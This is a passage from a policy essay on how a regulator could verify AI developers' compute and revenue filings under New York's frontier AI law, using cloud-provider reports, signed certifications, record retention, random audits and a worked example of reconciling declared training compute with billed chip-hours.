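For AI developers, the equivalent would be an annual statement from each cloud provider listing the chip-hours the developer bought, the type of chip and the dates. The developer would receive a copy so that it could correct mistakes. Cloud partners that sell a developer's models could report what customers paid in the same way. Providers don't see how efficiently the chips ran, so the developer would still have to supply that figure.

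Danish employers and banks generally gain nothing from helping a taxpayer cheat, but some cloud providers own shares in the developers they serve. Such a provider might accept a vague description of the work or overlook a customer's affiliate. The statute should make the provider liable for its own false statements.

A developer that owns its data centres is much like a self-employed taxpayer, because nobody else records its chip-hours. The company that sold the chips can report how many it delivered, but that measures only capacity. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. The seller's report would show that the owner ought to file, but not whether it had passed 10^26 operations.

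*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised reports on how the chips are used, and later inspect the sites to check the reports. The data would still come from the owner's equipment, so the inspections matter more than the reports. This fits the Danish results, in which audits changed behaviour precisely where no third party had reported the income. A regulator with limited staff should therefore audit developers with their own data centres more often than those that rent.

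Belfield also suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. A mild version would stop sellers from delivering large orders to any company without a filing number. This would make it hard for companies to avoid filing altogether, but it would also turn a reporting duty into something close to a licensing requirement. A regulator that was slow to issue numbers could hold up honest companies.

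### Signatures, records and audits

New York's portal checks that the filer has authority to act for the company, but a lawyer who has never seen the training logs could have that authority. A better rule would require signatures from both the executive in charge of computing and the finance chief. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their accounts personally. An executive who has to sign will ask the engineers for written confirmation, which is useful evidence later.

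Executives may demand expensive outside assurance before they sign an uncertain estimate, so the signature should confirm that the company followed the required method and left nothing out, not that the figure is exact. A signature gives little protection when a subsidiary has deceived head office.

The signed figure is hard to check without the records behind it. Prosecutors in the chip-smuggling cases brought charges more than a year and a half after the last alleged shipments, so a developer that could delete its logs after a year would often avoid being caught. Requiring developers to keep their logs for five years after a model's last use would be more sensible, and would match New York's look-back period for former owners.

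Logs, contracts and planning documents cost very little to keep, but checkpoints cost more because they are larger. A checkpoint that lets an examiner resume training of a model with 500 billion parameters is about 7 terabytes. Keeping 100 of them at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $168,000 a year. Each checkpoint is also a copy of the weights that someone could steal. The rule could require full logs but only a few checkpoints, and have the developer send the regulator cryptographic fingerprints of its records during training. If the developer produces a document three years later, the regulator can use the fingerprint to check whether it is the one that existed at the time. The fingerprint itself reveals nothing about the document's contents.

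The regulator should then start its audits with third-party reports that match no filing, because a sample of filings can't include a company that never filed. Among the filings, it should give more attention to companies that declare a figure just below a threshold, and choose some of the others at random.

If 40 companies file and the regulator audits a quarter of them at random each year, each company has a 76 percent chance of at least one audit in five years (1 − 0.75^5). A fixed rotation would audit every company within four years, but each company would know after its audit that it would not be audited again for the next three. Random selection also lets the regulator estimate how common false filings are, though not precisely with so few companies. Even if nine of the 40 filings were false, ten audits would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none of them.

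### Checking one filing

A developer declares 6 × 10^25 operations and $480 million of revenue for the same year, both below New York's thresholds. Its cloud provider reports 90 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10^26 operations if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 per second. Sales records show $560 million of revenue.

At that speed, the compute the developer declared would take only about 42 million chip-hours, which leaves 48 million unaccounted for. If the developer used all 90 million chip-hours for the declared run, each chip averaged 1.9 × 10^14 operations per second, or 19 percent of a peak of 10^15. That is just below the usual range for training. Both the unaccounted hours and the low speed could have many innocent explanations.

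| Possible explanation | Question for the developer | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| The chips also served customers | How many tokens did customers buy, and from which model? | Serving logs and customer bills |
| The developer ran experiments that failed | Did it use any of the resulting weights or data in the finished model? | Experiment logs and research plans |
| It trained several separate models | Did any of them start from another's weights or learn from its outputs? | Training settings for each run |
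| It paid for reserved chips that stood idle | For how many of the billed hours were the chips working? | Provider's activity logs |
| Many of the chips were older and slower | How many hours did it rent of each type? | Itemised invoices |
| The chips ran inefficiently | What speed did engineers measure before the run? | Test results and failure logs |
| Customers paid in advance for next year | Did deferred income rise by a similar amount? | Audited accounts |
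| A cloud partner recorded the full price of its sales | Which company controlled the service? | Partner contract and accounts given to investors |
| The sales records include tax, refunds or undelivered orders | Which entries are not revenue for this year? | Invoices and delivery dates |

The developer only has to explain part of each gap to stay below the thresholds. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours, so the developer has to show that at least 21 million of the 90 million were used for something other than training the model. If the chips ran at 5 × 10^14, it would have to account for 34 million. For revenue, it has to show that at least $60 million of the sales belong to another year or another company.

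A regulator can also check the answers against one another. Renting 48 million chip-hours at two dollars each costs $96 million, which is 17 percent of $560 million in sales, so serving customers is a believable explanation for those hours. It would be much less believable with sales of $20 million. If the developer can document only 25 million hours of serving, the other 65 million could have performed at most 9.4 × 10^25 operations at the assumed speed. The declared 6 × 10^25 would then be doubtful, but the model would still be below New York's threshold.

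Some accounts a developer gives will lead to a legal dispute rather than clear it of wrongdoing. For example, a developer that spent 30 million chip-hours generating private training data may sincerely believe that New York's law doesn't count them. A law with the European rules would clearly count them. Concealment is a more likely explanation if the developer gave its board or investors a higher figure for the same model or the same year's revenue, wrote its account only after the inquiry began, or changes its account each time a new record appears.

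The list of owners may show that a technology group controls the developer. The group's revenue then puts the developer far above $500 million, so the examiner can stop arguing about deferred income and concentrate on compute. The list also shows where else to look for chips, because an affiliate may have rented some in its own name. If the cloud provider is a large shareholder, the examiner should check the provider's figure of 90 million against electricity use or chip purchases.

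New York's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, but the basic duties depend on compute alone. An examiner who can quickly verify only one should usually choose compute.

### Secrecy, security and small firms

Developers have an interest in keeping some of these numbers private, because a competitor that knows a model's exact compute and can measure its abilities can tell how efficient the developer's methods are. The California report sensibly suggests that developers can publish, with little harm to themselves, what their competitors already know, and can give sensitive information to the government if the government has good information security. It adds that companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

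Compute could follow that pattern. The developer would file the exact figure in confidence, and the regulator would publish only a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26. An engineer who had worked on a larger run could then notice that the published range was too low, which wouldn't be possible if the filing were fully confidential.

New York would have to change its law before requiring more detailed disclosures, because the act doesn't exempt disclosure statements from public-records requests. If DIGIT added exact compute figures to the statement now, a competitor could request them, and the developer would have to argue that they were trade secrets. The drafter should first write an exemption for the statements, and let the regulator share the figures with the Attorney General so that secrecy doesn't prevent enforcement.

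A central file on every developer's clusters would also attract spies. The regulator can reduce that risk by collecting only totals and fingerprints, and examining detailed logs at the developer's premises. It rarely needs the model weights and doesn't need to keep a copy of them.

The First Amendment also limits what a state can make companies disclose. The California report notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and complying isn't unduly burdensome. Chip-hours and revenue meet the first condition more easily than a company's opinion of its own risks.

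Whether the burden is reasonable depends mainly on where the lower threshold is set. If a negative declaration costs $20,000 to prepare, that is about 0.14 percent of the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, but 14 percent of the cost of a run of 10^23, which is about $140,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold partly for this reason, and also because regulators have limited time and technical expertise. A declaration threshold of 10^25 addresses most of that concern, as long as companies below 10^26 have to file nothing except the declaration.

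The regulator could make even that easier by filling in part of the form in advance, as the Danish tax authority does for taxpayers with figures from employers and banks. A small developer that rents all its chips could receive a form with its chip-hours already entered, add its token count and parameter count, and sign it.
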